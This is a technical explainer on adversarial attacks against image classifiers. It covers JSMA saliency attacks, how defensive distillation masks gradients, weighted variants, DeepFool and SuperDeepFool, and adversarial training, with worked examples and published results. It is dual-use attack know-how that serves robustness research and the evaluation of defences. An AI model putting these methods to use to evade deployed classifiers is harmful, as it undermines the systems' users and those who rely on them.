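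In the three-class example, A leads B by 1 and B has a probability of 0.19. Multiplying all the logits by 100 increases the lead to 100 and cuts B's probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With a lead of 105, standard 32-bit arithmetic would round the probability and its derivatives to zero, so the softmax attack couldn't rank the pixels. But multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so the decision boundary and the input's distance from it stay the same.

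Wiyatno and Xu tested both versions of JSMA on networks distilled at temperature 100, with no limit on the number of changes. On MNIST, the increasing attack succeeded on 0.1% of images with softmax and 100% with logits. On CIFAR-10, the softmax attack succeeded on 4.5% of images and the logit attack on 100%. The logit attack changed an average of 37.1 pixels on the distilled MNIST network, fewer than the 52.0 it needed at temperature 1.

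Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence with a modified softmax attack. They divided the logits by the temperature T before applying softmax, which restored usable derivatives. They also replaced the product −α × β with the difference α − β and searched for one pixel at a time. On MNIST at temperature 100, this attack reached the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts and changed an average of 36.4 pixels. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed an average of 45 pixels, although they caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

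They found that searching single pixels instead of pairs did not reduce the success rate, as expected from the softmax formula, where the best pair is the two best single pixels. Replacing the product with the difference does not change the ranking either, because α − β equals 2α when β is −α. The replacement matters only when no pixel has a positive derivative, because the original attack then stops, while the modified one continues with the least harmful choice.

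An attacker doesn't need to know the temperature. Ranking pixels by the bracketed term in the softmax formula gives the same order as the softmax attack, without the vanishing factor Fₜ. This term is the derivative of the target's log-probability, and software can compute it directly from the logits. On a saturated network, it becomes the target's logit derivative minus the leading class's.

Contrary to later results, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the logit version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks, because larger logits magnify irrelevant changes in unlikely classes. But scaling alone can't stop the logit attack. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every a and b by 100 and every score by 10,000, which leaves the signs and the ranking unchanged. Carlini and Wagner report that all earlier attacks failed but give no separate success rate for the logit version. Wiyatno and Xu's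 direct measurement is better evidence, though it covers only the easiest target for each image.

Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and they could not explain why. However, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks than theirs, including one it calls TGSM, also get past the defence.

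### Recognising gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a clear case of gradient masking. The low success rate came from derivatives that the attack could not use, while harmful perturbations remained about as close as before. Several symptoms in these experiments can help someone judging a different defence:

- **Vanishing derivatives.** The softmax output is almost exactly 0 or 1 for every class, and its derivatives are zero on most inputs.
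- **A large difference between output layers.** Success jumped from 0.1% to 100% when the attack used logits instead of softmax.
- **Failure without a size limit.** An attack that can change every pixel should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the search has probably failed.
- **Very small perturbations in the few successes.** The softmax attack changed an average of only 2.6 pixels when it succeeded on the distilled MNIST network. Those few images were probably already close to the boundary.
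- **Conflicting results from a stronger attack.** JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, but the average distance that Carlini and Wagner found with their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).
- **Successful transfer from an undefended network.** Perturbed images that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin also fooled the distilled network. Transfer reached 100% when the target's logit led by 40 on the ordinary network, compared with about 20 for transfer between two ordinary networks.

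None of these symptoms proves gradient masking by itself, and a defence without them may still be weak. Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. For a saliency attack, this means counting the features with nonzero scores in the first round and repeating the attack on the logits.

### Choosing the target and direction

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can run the targeted attack once for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. On MNIST this takes nine runs per image. Wiyatno and Xu proposed a non-targeted version that needs only one run. It lowers the score of the correct class instead of raising a target class's score, so it uses the decreasing map when raising features and the increasing map when lowering them. It stops when the classifier predicts any other class.

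Their maximal version also chooses whether to raise or lower the pixels. In each round it scores both changes to every pair of pixels for every class, including the correct one, and makes the change with the highest score. To avoid going back and forth, it removes a pixel from the search after reversing an earlier change to that pixel.

The following averages come from the networks trained at temperature 1, where every version of the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images. The targeted results cover only the easiest wrong class.

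| Features changed | MNIST, softmax | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| Targeted, lowering | 16.9 | 44.5 | 19.3 | 54.3 |
| Non-targeted, raising | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| Non-targeted, lowering | 17.8 | 19.0 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

Removing the target class adds only a few changes when the attack uses softmax outputs, but cuts the number of changes by about half or more when it uses logits. This is probably because the leading class is only one of nine classes to lower in the targeted logit map, whereas it is the only one to lower in the non-targeted map.

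Wiyatno and Xu recommend the maximal version for all their datasets, but the table only partly supports this. The maximal version needed the fewest changes on MNIST, but the targeted softmax attack that raised features did better on CIFAR-10. More freedom in each round doesn't guarantee that a greedy search will do better, because the search may start towards one class and then switch to another.

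Lowering features can still be worthwhile when L2 size matters. On CIFAR-10, the targeted softmax attack changed more features when lowering them than when raising them, but the average L2 size was smaller (1.84 versus 2.16). Wiyatno and Xu attribute this to the many dark areas in the images, where pixel values can't decrease much.

### Choosing the step size

A step of θ = 1 suits an attacker trying to minimise L0, because smaller steps change more features. But they can also greatly reduce the L2 size. Wiyatno and Xu ran the maximal softmax attack with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any feature. On MNIST, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On CIFAR-10, the number of changes rose from 17.4 to 23.3 and the L2 size fell from 2.16 to 0.54. The success rate remained above 98% on both datasets. Wiyatno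 and Xu changed the step and the limit together, so the results don't show the separate effect of each.

Smaller steps also make the derivatives more reliable, because the attack recomputes them more often. The previous section gave a maximum error of λ/2 for a full step. For a step of θ, the maximum is λθ²/2, so ten steps of 0.1 on the same pixel have a combined error of at most λ/20.

With small steps, the attacker should limit the number of changed pixels rather than the number of rounds. The usual limit on rounds assumes that each round finishes changing two pixels, but at θ = 0.1, the 56 rounds allowed in the original MNIST experiment could take only about 11 pixels from black to white. The attacker should also round the final image and check that the classifier still gets it wrong, because image files store whole brightness levels and a step of 0.1 equals 25.5 levels in an 8-bit image.

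### Weighting the classes

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, tried to keep the logit derivatives while giving less weight to unlikely classes. Their weighted JSMA leaves a unchanged and multiplies each rival's derivative by its probability:

bᵢ = Σ_{k≠t} Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

A second variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies a and b by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the feature can still increase. The original map does not include this factor.

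The weighting helps in the three-class case where the original attack lowered x1, which did not help it reach C. With the probabilities as weights, b for x1 falls from +1 to −0.52 + 0.38 = −0.14, and x1 scores zero. The softmax attack would still make a useless change, because lowering B raises C's probability even though C gets no closer to A.

On MNIST test images, Combey and colleagues found that the original logit attack reached the target in 87.3% of attempts, the weighted version in 97.0% and the Taylor version in 98.7%. The three attacks changed an average of 44.6, 38.1 and 35.5 pixels, respectively. Success rates improved similarly on CIFAR-10, from 84.9% for the original attack to 95.0% for the weighted version and 97.0% for the Taylor version.

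The size of the improvement depends on the network. Combey and colleagues also trained a network with accuracy close to that of the one in the original JSMA paper. On that network, the original attack succeeded 96.7% of the time, while both new versions succeeded more than 99.5% of the time. They say they chose the other network for the main experiments partly because it gave their attacks a bigger advantage.

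Their main targeted comparison also omits the softmax version of JSMA, which already weights classes by probability. A separate experiment on German traffic signs suggests that this version would have been a strong competitor. In that experiment, non-targeted attacks that changed 1% of the features fooled the network they were computed on 65.9% of the time with the original logit version, 75.4% with the weighted logit version and 75.3% with the original softmax version. The Taylor logit version reached 78.6%, so accounting for how much each feature can still change seems to help beyond the weighting.

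Another likely advantage of the weighted map over softmax is that the attack should still work after defensive distillation, although Combey and colleagues did not test this. On a saturated network, the leading class has a probability near 1 and the others near 0, so b becomes the derivative of the leading class's logit, which does not vanish.

### The cost of searching pairs

Searching all pairs of n features takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per round. This is manageable for small images but grows quickly:

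| Image | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Storing one 32-bit score for every pair of input values in an ImageNet image would take about 144 gigabytes. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA at this size and recorded a success rate of 0% for both the logit and softmax versions. They add that success drops sharply without the pair search. That may be true for logits, but the softmax version never needs to search pairs. It scored 0% because an unnecessary computation was too large to run, so the result is not evidence of how well it would work on ImageNet.

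For smaller images, better code can make the attack much faster. Carlini and Wagner made the JSMA implementation in CleverHans, a library of attacks, 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. Combey and colleagues sped up the attack by processing many images at once. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images with every possible target took 3,964 seconds one at a time and about 250 seconds in batches of 1,000. Batching removed most of the speed advantage of their own versions of JSMA, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

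The attack can also search single features instead of pairs. This can give worse results with logits, and Combey and colleagues found that pairs also worked better for their weighted maps, even though searching pairs takes more computation in each round.

An attacker can also shorten the pair search without changing its result. A pixel p cannot belong to the best pair if two other pixels each have a higher a and a lower b, because at least one of them is not p's partner, and swapping it in for p would increase the score. The attacker can therefore sort the pixels, discard every pixel that meets this condition, and search only the pairs that remain.

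## Stepping to the nearest decision boundary with DeepFool

DeepFool uses derivatives to calculate the direction and length of the shortest path to another class, whereas JSMA uses them to choose which features to change. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current input, takes the shortest step to another class under that approximation, and repeats until the decision changes.

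### Two classes with a flat boundary

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and a single score:

f(x) = w · x + b

The classifier picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. Among all perturbations of the same L2 size, one parallel to w changes the score the most, so the shortest path to the boundary runs along w, which is the boundary normal. The perturbation that just reaches the boundary from x₀ is:

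r = −f(x₀) ÷ ‖w‖² × w

For a linear classifier, the smallest step from an input x₀ to the decision boundary has L2 size |f(x₀)| ÷ ‖w‖, where f(x₀) is the input's score and w is the weight vector. The score alone therefore doesn't show how close an input is to the boundary. An input with a score of 1 is at a distance of 1 if w has length 1, but only 0.1 if w has length 10.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the input can leave its class across several boundaries. Write c for the original class and Z for the logits, as before. Two quantities describe each rival class k, namely how far its logit is behind and the direction that closes this gap fastest:

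gₖ = Z_c − Zₖ

vₖ = ∇Zₖ − ∇Z_c

In a linear classifier, the inputs assigned to class c form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and each face is part of the boundary with one rival. The distance to the boundary with class k is:

dₖ = gₖ ÷ ‖vₖ‖

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues choose the class l with the smallest distance and move the input straight to that boundary:

r = g_l ÷ ‖v_l‖² × v_l

The path cannot enter a third class, because the boundary with that class would then be closer. For a linear classifier, r is therefore the smallest perturbation under L2, as long as the perturbed features stay in their legal range.

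In the three-class example, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A, and the two rivals compare as follows:

| Rival | Gap g | Normal v | Length of v | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0.3 |

C has the second-highest score, but the boundary with B is closer because the gap between A's and B's scores closes 2.5 times as fast as the gap between A's and C's. DeepFool therefore adds 1/25 × (3, 4, 0) = (0.12, 0.16, 0) to the input. At the new input, (0.62, 0.66, 0.5), A and B tie at 1.56 and C scores 0.96.

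On the same input, JSMA changed only x2, raising it by 0.5. DeepFool changed two features, but its perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for JSMA.

### Repeating the step on a neural network

A neural network's logits are approximately linear in a small region around any input. DeepFool uses this approximation to choose a step, then makes a new approximation at the place where it lands. The original class c stays fixed throughout:

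1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current input xᵢ.
2. For each rival class k, compute the gap gₖ and the direction vₖ.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest gₖ ÷ ‖vₖ‖.
4. Add rᵢ = g_l ÷ ‖v_l‖² × v_l to the input.
5. Stop if the classifier no longer outputs c. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack then adds up the steps and multiplies the total by 1 + η. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η to 0.02, a 2% overshoot. In the three-class example, the overshoot changes the perturbation to (0.1224, 0.1632, 0) and puts B ahead of A by 0.02.

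The overshoot matters because the steps can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. For example, in a two-class classifier with one unrestricted feature and the score f(x) = x² − 1, the first three steps from x = 2 give 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, each closer to the boundary at 1 but still on the original side. Increasing the total change by 2% moves the input to 0.98, which changes the decision.

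This calculation is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With one feature, each step is −f ÷ f′. With many features, the linear approximation equals zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool goes to the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class attack as an existing technique, the normal flow algorithm. *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems* (Walker and Watson, 1990) gives a local convergence analysis of this algorithm, which applies when the search starts close enough to a solution.

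*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives a convergence condition for DeepFool itself, again with two classes. Near the input, the score's gradient must have length at least ζ and change at a rate of at most β. A boundary point must also lie within a distance ε of the input, where ε is smaller than (ζ/β)².

However, the exact threshold is doubtful because it depends on the pixel scale. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies ε by 255 but (ζ/β)² by 255², so the condition can hold on one scale and fail on the other, even though the attack takes equivalent steps on both.

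The original paper's formula for the approximate polyhedron multiplies the gradients by x, but the correct factor for a linear approximation around xᵢ is x − xᵢ. Implementations should therefore follow the paper's algorithm instead of this formula.

### Why the perturbation may not be the smallest

Reaching the boundary is easier than finding its nearest point. For example, a classifier might have two unrestricted features and the score f(x1, x2) = 1 − x2 − x1². At (0, 0) the score is 1 and its gradient is (0, −1), so DeepFool moves an L2 distance of 1 in one step to (0, 1), exactly on the boundary. But the boundary curves back towards the input on both sides, and its nearest points, (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), are 0.87 away.

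In this example, DeepFool's perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The smallest perturbation must do this, but a right angle doesn't prove that the attack has found the smallest one. When the search takes several steps, their sum may not meet the boundary at a right angle, because each step follows the gradient at a different input.

The last step can also land well past the boundary. For example, if the score is f(x) = 1 − x² and DeepFool starts at x = 0.5, its first step goes to 1.25, past the boundary at 1. It stops there because the decision has changed, and returns a perturbation of 0.75 when 0.5 would have been enough. In later measurements, DeepFool often went further than necessary on modern networks.

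With several classes, the search can also change direction partway. Suppose the boundary with B appears to be 0.3 away, and the boundary with C is flat, 0.35 away, and at a right angle to the first. DeepFool moves 0.3 towards B, but B's boundary turns out to be another 0.4 away. C is now closer, so DeepFool moves 0.35 towards C. The algorithm keeps the first step even though it no longer helps, so the total perturbation has an L2 size of 0.46, while going straight to C would have taken 0.35.

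Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-class attack is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They believe its perturbations are good approximations because they are very small in practice, which is weak evidence on its own. A better reason is that trained image networks tend to have fairly flat boundaries near their inputs, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods with a provable estimate of the error for inputs close to the boundary.

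### Other measures of size

The same approach works for other measures of size. For the Lp size of a perturbation, let q = p ÷ (p − 1). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation can change a linear score:

|v · r| ≤ ‖v‖_q × ‖r‖ₚ

Closing a gap of g therefore takes a perturbation of at least g ÷ ‖v‖_q. DeepFool chooses the class with the smallest such distance, then changes each feature j by:

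rⱼ = g ÷ ‖v‖_q^q × |vⱼ|^(q−1) × sign(vⱼ)

With p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the L2 step. For L-infinity, q is 1 and every feature with a nonzero vⱼ changes by the same amount, g ÷ ‖v‖₁. This resembles the fast gradient sign method, but DeepFool takes the signs from the gradient of the difference between two logits and calculates the step length instead of using a preset ε.

For L1, q would be infinite, so the formula works only as a limit. As q grows, the largest entry of v dominates, and in the limit the whole change falls on that feature. The three-class example gives a different perturbation for each measure:

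| Measure | Distance to B | Distance to C | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | (0, 0.25, 0) |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.12, 0.16, 0) |
| L-infinity | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.3 | (1/7, 1/7, 0) |

The L1 version changes only x2, as JSMA did, but stops at the tie instead of going on to the maximum. On an image, a single pixel usually can't change enough to close the whole gap, a problem that the later attack SparseFool addresses. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) developed another minimum-norm attack for all three measures. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe it as inspired by DeepFool's geometry.

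An attacker may also want to restrict the directions of the perturbation. In *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) does this by replacing each vₖ with its projection onto the permitted directions. If the attacker in the three-class example can change only x1 and x3, the projection turns (3, 4, 0) into (3, 0, 0). The distance to B rises to 0.33, while the distance to C stays at 0.3, so C becomes the nearest class.

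Moosavi Dezfooli uses this version to confine perturbations to chosen spatial frequencies. In one example image, a low-frequency perturbation was imperceptible, and a mid-frequency one slightly changed the texture. The restricted attack also needs less information about the classifier, because it uses only the projected gradients.

### Running the attack

Two public implementations show how much the written algorithm leaves open. CleverHans, the library that also includes JSMA, has an L2 version for TensorFlow, a software framework for neural networks. *deepfool.py* is a short version for PyTorch, another such framework. Their default settings look similar, but they handle several steps differently:

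| | CleverHans | *deepfool.py* |
|---|---|---|
| Classes considered | ten highest logits, chosen again at each step | ten highest logits at the original input |
| Maximum number of steps | 50 | 50 |
| 2% overshoot | after the last check of the decision | before every check |
| Pixel range | clipped at every step | no limit |

The ten classes include the original one, so each step compares nine other classes. Considering fewer classes saves time but can miss the nearest boundary. In the three-class example, an attack that considered only A and its runner-up C would report a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.2. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the default setting leaves out 990 of them at each step. Someone reporting distances should repeat the attack with more classes on a sample of images and check whether the distances shrink.

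The saving is large because *deepfool.py* makes one backward pass per class at each step. Three steps take 30 passes with ten classes and 3,000 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than four steps on modern image classifiers. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they counted an average of 14 gradient computations per image for DeepFool and 90,000 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

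Both implementations use logits because softmax makes the scores nonlinear between the input and the boundary. In the example, DeepFool on the softmax output would estimate the distance to B as 0.26 instead of 0.2 and step past the boundary. After defensive distillation, the softmax gradients can also vanish, as they did for JSMA. Logits should avoid this problem, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the size of DeepFool's step.

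The original algorithm does not keep pixels within their valid range, so its output may not be a valid image, and the distance it reports can be too small. If the three-class example starts at (0.1, 0.98, 0.5), B's score is 0.28 below A's, and DeepFool finds a boundary point 0.056 away, where x2 is about 1.02. The nearest boundary point within the valid range has x1 at 0.167 and x2 at 1, and is 0.070 away. The size of an out-of-range perturbation is therefore not an upper bound on the size of the smallest valid one.

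Clipping at every step keeps the values in range but can slow the attack. In this example, x2 reaches its limit after one step, but each later step still includes an increase to x2. Clipping discards that increase, and the remaining change to x1 closes only 36% of the gap. The CleverHans version would take 22 steps to change the decision of a completely linear classifier. The attack would take only two steps if it left x2 out of the calculation once x2 reached 1, as in the version with restricted directions.

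Both implementations return a perturbation after 50 steps even if the attack has failed, so the user needs to count successes separately. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool succeeded on only 93.4% of images against an MNIST network trained for robustness. CleverHans also adds the overshoot and clips the image again after its last check, so the user should round the final image, as with JSMA, and then run the classifier on it.

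DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so it cannot aim at a chosen class, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) state in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. An attacker can adapt it by considering only the target class in each step and continuing until the classifier outputs that class. But the adapted attack loses the guarantee even for a linear classifier, because a third class may have the highest score where the original class and the target tie.

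The same technical report recommends publishing the library version and all settings with any result. For DeepFool, the settings should include the number of classes, the overshoot, and how the pixel range was treated.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks in 2015. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations relative to the images, with the time per image in brackets:

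| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
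| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

DeepFool usually succeeded in fewer than three steps. It was at least 30 times as fast as the method of Szegedy and colleagues and found slightly smaller perturbations on average. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times as fast as DeepFool, but its perturbations were much larger. On GoogLeNet, they averaged 0.047, about 25 times DeepFool's average of 0.0019. The ImageNet times come from a graphics processor and the others from a laptop without one, so they are comparable only within a row.

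Measuring perturbations in L2 puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because the method is designed to keep them small under L-infinity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore also ran the L-infinity version of DeepFool on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Under L-infinity, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times under L2. On the MNIST LeNet, for example, the relative size was 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.10 for DeepFool. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but the choice of norm accounted for part of its advantage under L2.

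The results also suggest that accuracy and robustness are separate properties. GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet, and Network in Network made fewer than LeNet on CIFAR-10, but in both pairs a smaller perturbation was enough to change the more accurate network's decision. On MNIST, however, the more accurate network was also more robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the ImageNet perturbations as 1,000 times smaller than the images, although the ratio of 0.0019 is closer to 1/500. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of half the maximum, this ratio corresponds to a typical change of about a quarter of one level in an 8-bit file, so rounding could remove much of the perturbation. The averages are better understood as estimates of distance to the boundary than as evidence that the attack would still work after the image is saved.

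### Training on DeepFool images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then used the perturbed images to train the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks further. For each network, they generated one set of images with DeepFool and another with the fast gradient sign method. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set for five epochs, or passes through the data, at half the original learning rate. They also trained a copy on unaltered images for comparison.

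Training on DeepFool images increased the average distance by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Some of the improvement appeared after a single epoch. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes reduced the distance instead. The test errors showed a similar contrast:

| Network | Before | DeepFool images | Fast gradient sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
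| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The small gains in accuracy may come partly from the extra training. The "before" figures, which the original paper labels "clean", are identical to the networks' errors at the start of the experiments, so they don't show what five more epochs on unaltered images would have achieved. The robustness gains are probably overstated, as in the JSMA retraining experiment, because DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the robustness.

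Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that training on fast gradient sign images did harm because the perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training, keeping their directions the same. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became. On MNIST, magnification can turn a 1 into an image that looks like a 7 but is still labeled 1, so the network learns from a wrong label. Size alone can therefore do harm, although the two attacks also differ in direction, which may account for some of the damage.

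A further experiment showed how a coarse attack can distort the evaluation of a training method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained Network in Network on fast gradient sign images at a tenth of the original learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both attacks. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which the fast gradient sign method missed. The fast gradient sign method also exaggerated the effect of the training. (A caption in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis names DeepFool as the source of the training images, but the thesis text and the original paper both name the fast gradient sign method.)

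Later adversarial training mostly used attacks other than DeepFool. According to the 2018 CleverHans report, the most effective method on MNIST was training against repeated gradient steps from random starting points, within a fixed limit on perturbation size. On ImageNet, it was ensemble adversarial training, which uses attacks computed on several networks. Moosavi Dezfooli, who had developed DeepFool, also concluded in 2019 that training on examples from an iterative gradient attack worked best.

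One likely reason is that DeepFool's images lie just beyond the boundary, so a network can classify them correctly after its boundary moves a little. A fixed-budget attack keeps searching the whole permitted region for inputs the network misclassifies. The 2015 experiments also reused the same perturbed images in all five epochs, so the training did not address weaknesses that appeared as the network changed.

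Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues returned to minimum-norm training with SuperDeepFool, which adds a step to DeepFool to correct the direction of the perturbation. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs on unaltered images, then for 60 epochs on images with perturbations of at most 2.6 in L2 norm. Its test accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for an earlier network trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack.

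The size of the robustness gain depended heavily on the test. With SuperDeepFool, the median distance was 1.01 for the new network and 0.73 for the earlier one. With FMN, a different minimum-norm attack, both medians were 1.43, probably because FMN missed the smaller perturbations that SuperDeepFool found. Under AutoAttack, the new network did about 8.4% better at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but only 0.6% better at an L2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy at 0.5 can stay almost unchanged when the median rises if most of the improvement is on images whose distance was already greater than 0.5.

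## Checking whether a perturbation is the smallest

DeepFool doesn't indicate how far the distance it returns exceeds the true minimum. Two properties of the smallest L2 perturbation help check this. It ends exactly on the decision boundary, because if it went further, a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also work. It is also parallel to the boundary normal at that point, because otherwise moving its end point slightly along the boundary would make it shorter.

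The second property can fail when a pixel limit prevents a perturbation along the normal from reaching the decision boundary. In the previous section's example at (0.1, 0.98, 0.5), the smallest valid perturbation is about (0.067, 0.02, 0), which is not parallel to the normal (3, 4, 0).

### The shrinking test and the angle test

The shrinking test multiplies a perturbation by a factor γ below 1 and runs the classifier again. If the decision is still wrong, the perturbation was longer than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who developed SuperDeepFool, tried a hundred values of γ on DeepFool's perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The share of images still misclassified dropped sharply near γ = 0.9. It would have dropped just below γ = 1 if DeepFool had stopped at the boundary, so a typical perturbation was about 10% longer than its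 direction required. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of this.

The angle test first shortens the perturbation until it ends on the decision boundary, then computes the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal at that point. A cosine of 1 means they are parallel. On the same network, the cosines for DeepFool's perturbations did not cluster around 1.

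Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also measured the cosine at the point where each perturbation originally ended. It was 0.89 on LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees. These figures combine the effects of the two faults, because the gradient beyond the boundary can differ from the boundary's normal.

A perturbation can pass both tests and still not be the smallest, as in the previous section's example with the score 1 − x2 − x1², where DeepFool's result is 15% longer than the minimum.

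### How SuperDeepFool corrects the direction

SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the decision changes, at a point x_b. It then computes the normal v there, which is the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's logit. Finally, it treats the boundary as a flat surface through x_b and moves to the point on that surface nearest to the original input x₀:

x = x₀ + ((x_b − x₀) · v ÷ ‖v‖²) × v

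This projection keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to v. If the new point is still in the wrong class, the attack stops. Otherwise, it runs DeepFool again from that point.

A two-class classifier with two unrestricted features and the score f = x1x2 − 1 shows the effect. Its boundary is the curve x1x2 = 1, and the gradient of f is (x2, x1). The attack starts at (2, 1), where the score is 1. For simplicity, this example takes two DeepFool steps before the projection, although the second ends just short of the boundary:

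| Stage | Point | Score | Perturbation length | Angle to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DeepFool step | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.447 | 8.1° |
| Second DeepFool step | (1.787, 0.560) | 0.0005 | 0.4890 | 8.5° |
| Projection | (1.855, 0.538) | −0.0009 | 0.4837 | 1.2° |
| True minimum | (1.867, 0.536) | 0 | 0.4831 | 0° |

After the second step, the perturbation is (−0.213, −0.440) and the gradient is (0.560, 1.787). Their dot product is −0.906 and the squared length of the gradient is 3.506, so projecting the perturbation onto the gradient gives −0.258 times the gradient, or (−0.145, −0.462). This new perturbation changes the decision and is about 0.1% longer than the minimum.

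The projection crosses the boundary here because the region of the original class is convex, so a line tangent to the boundary lies outside that region. If the region of the wrong class were convex instead, the projected point would usually fall short of the boundary, and SuperDeepFool would need another round.

### What the convergence results guarantee

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove separate results for the two operations. Their condition for DeepFool's steps, given in the previous section, is that a boundary lies within a distance ε < (ζ/β)², where ζ is the gradient's minimum length and β is its maximum rate of change. But their proof uses βε/ζ² < 1, which is the same condition only when β = 1.

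A condition that compared ε with a multiple of ζ/β would not depend on the pixel scale. Under the same assumptions about the gradient, the length of each step is at most β/(2ζ) times the square of the previous step's length, so the steps shrink very quickly once they are small. In the example, the first two steps have lengths 0.447 and 0.042, and a third would have length about 0.0003.

Repeating the projection either makes the perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrinks it to zero. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so the perturbation never grows. But projection alone doesn't ensure that the perturbation reaches the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, for example, every perturbation along the boundary's normal is already parallel to the gradient, whether or not it reaches the boundary. SuperDeepFool therefore needs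 both DeepFool steps and projections, and there is no proof yet that alternating them converges.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the best results came from going all the way to the boundary before each projection:

| Attack | Median L2 size | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| One step, one projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| One step, three projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three steps, one projection | 0.11 | 30 |
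| Steps until the decision changes, one projection | 0.10 | 32 |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated projections undo some of the progress towards the boundary.
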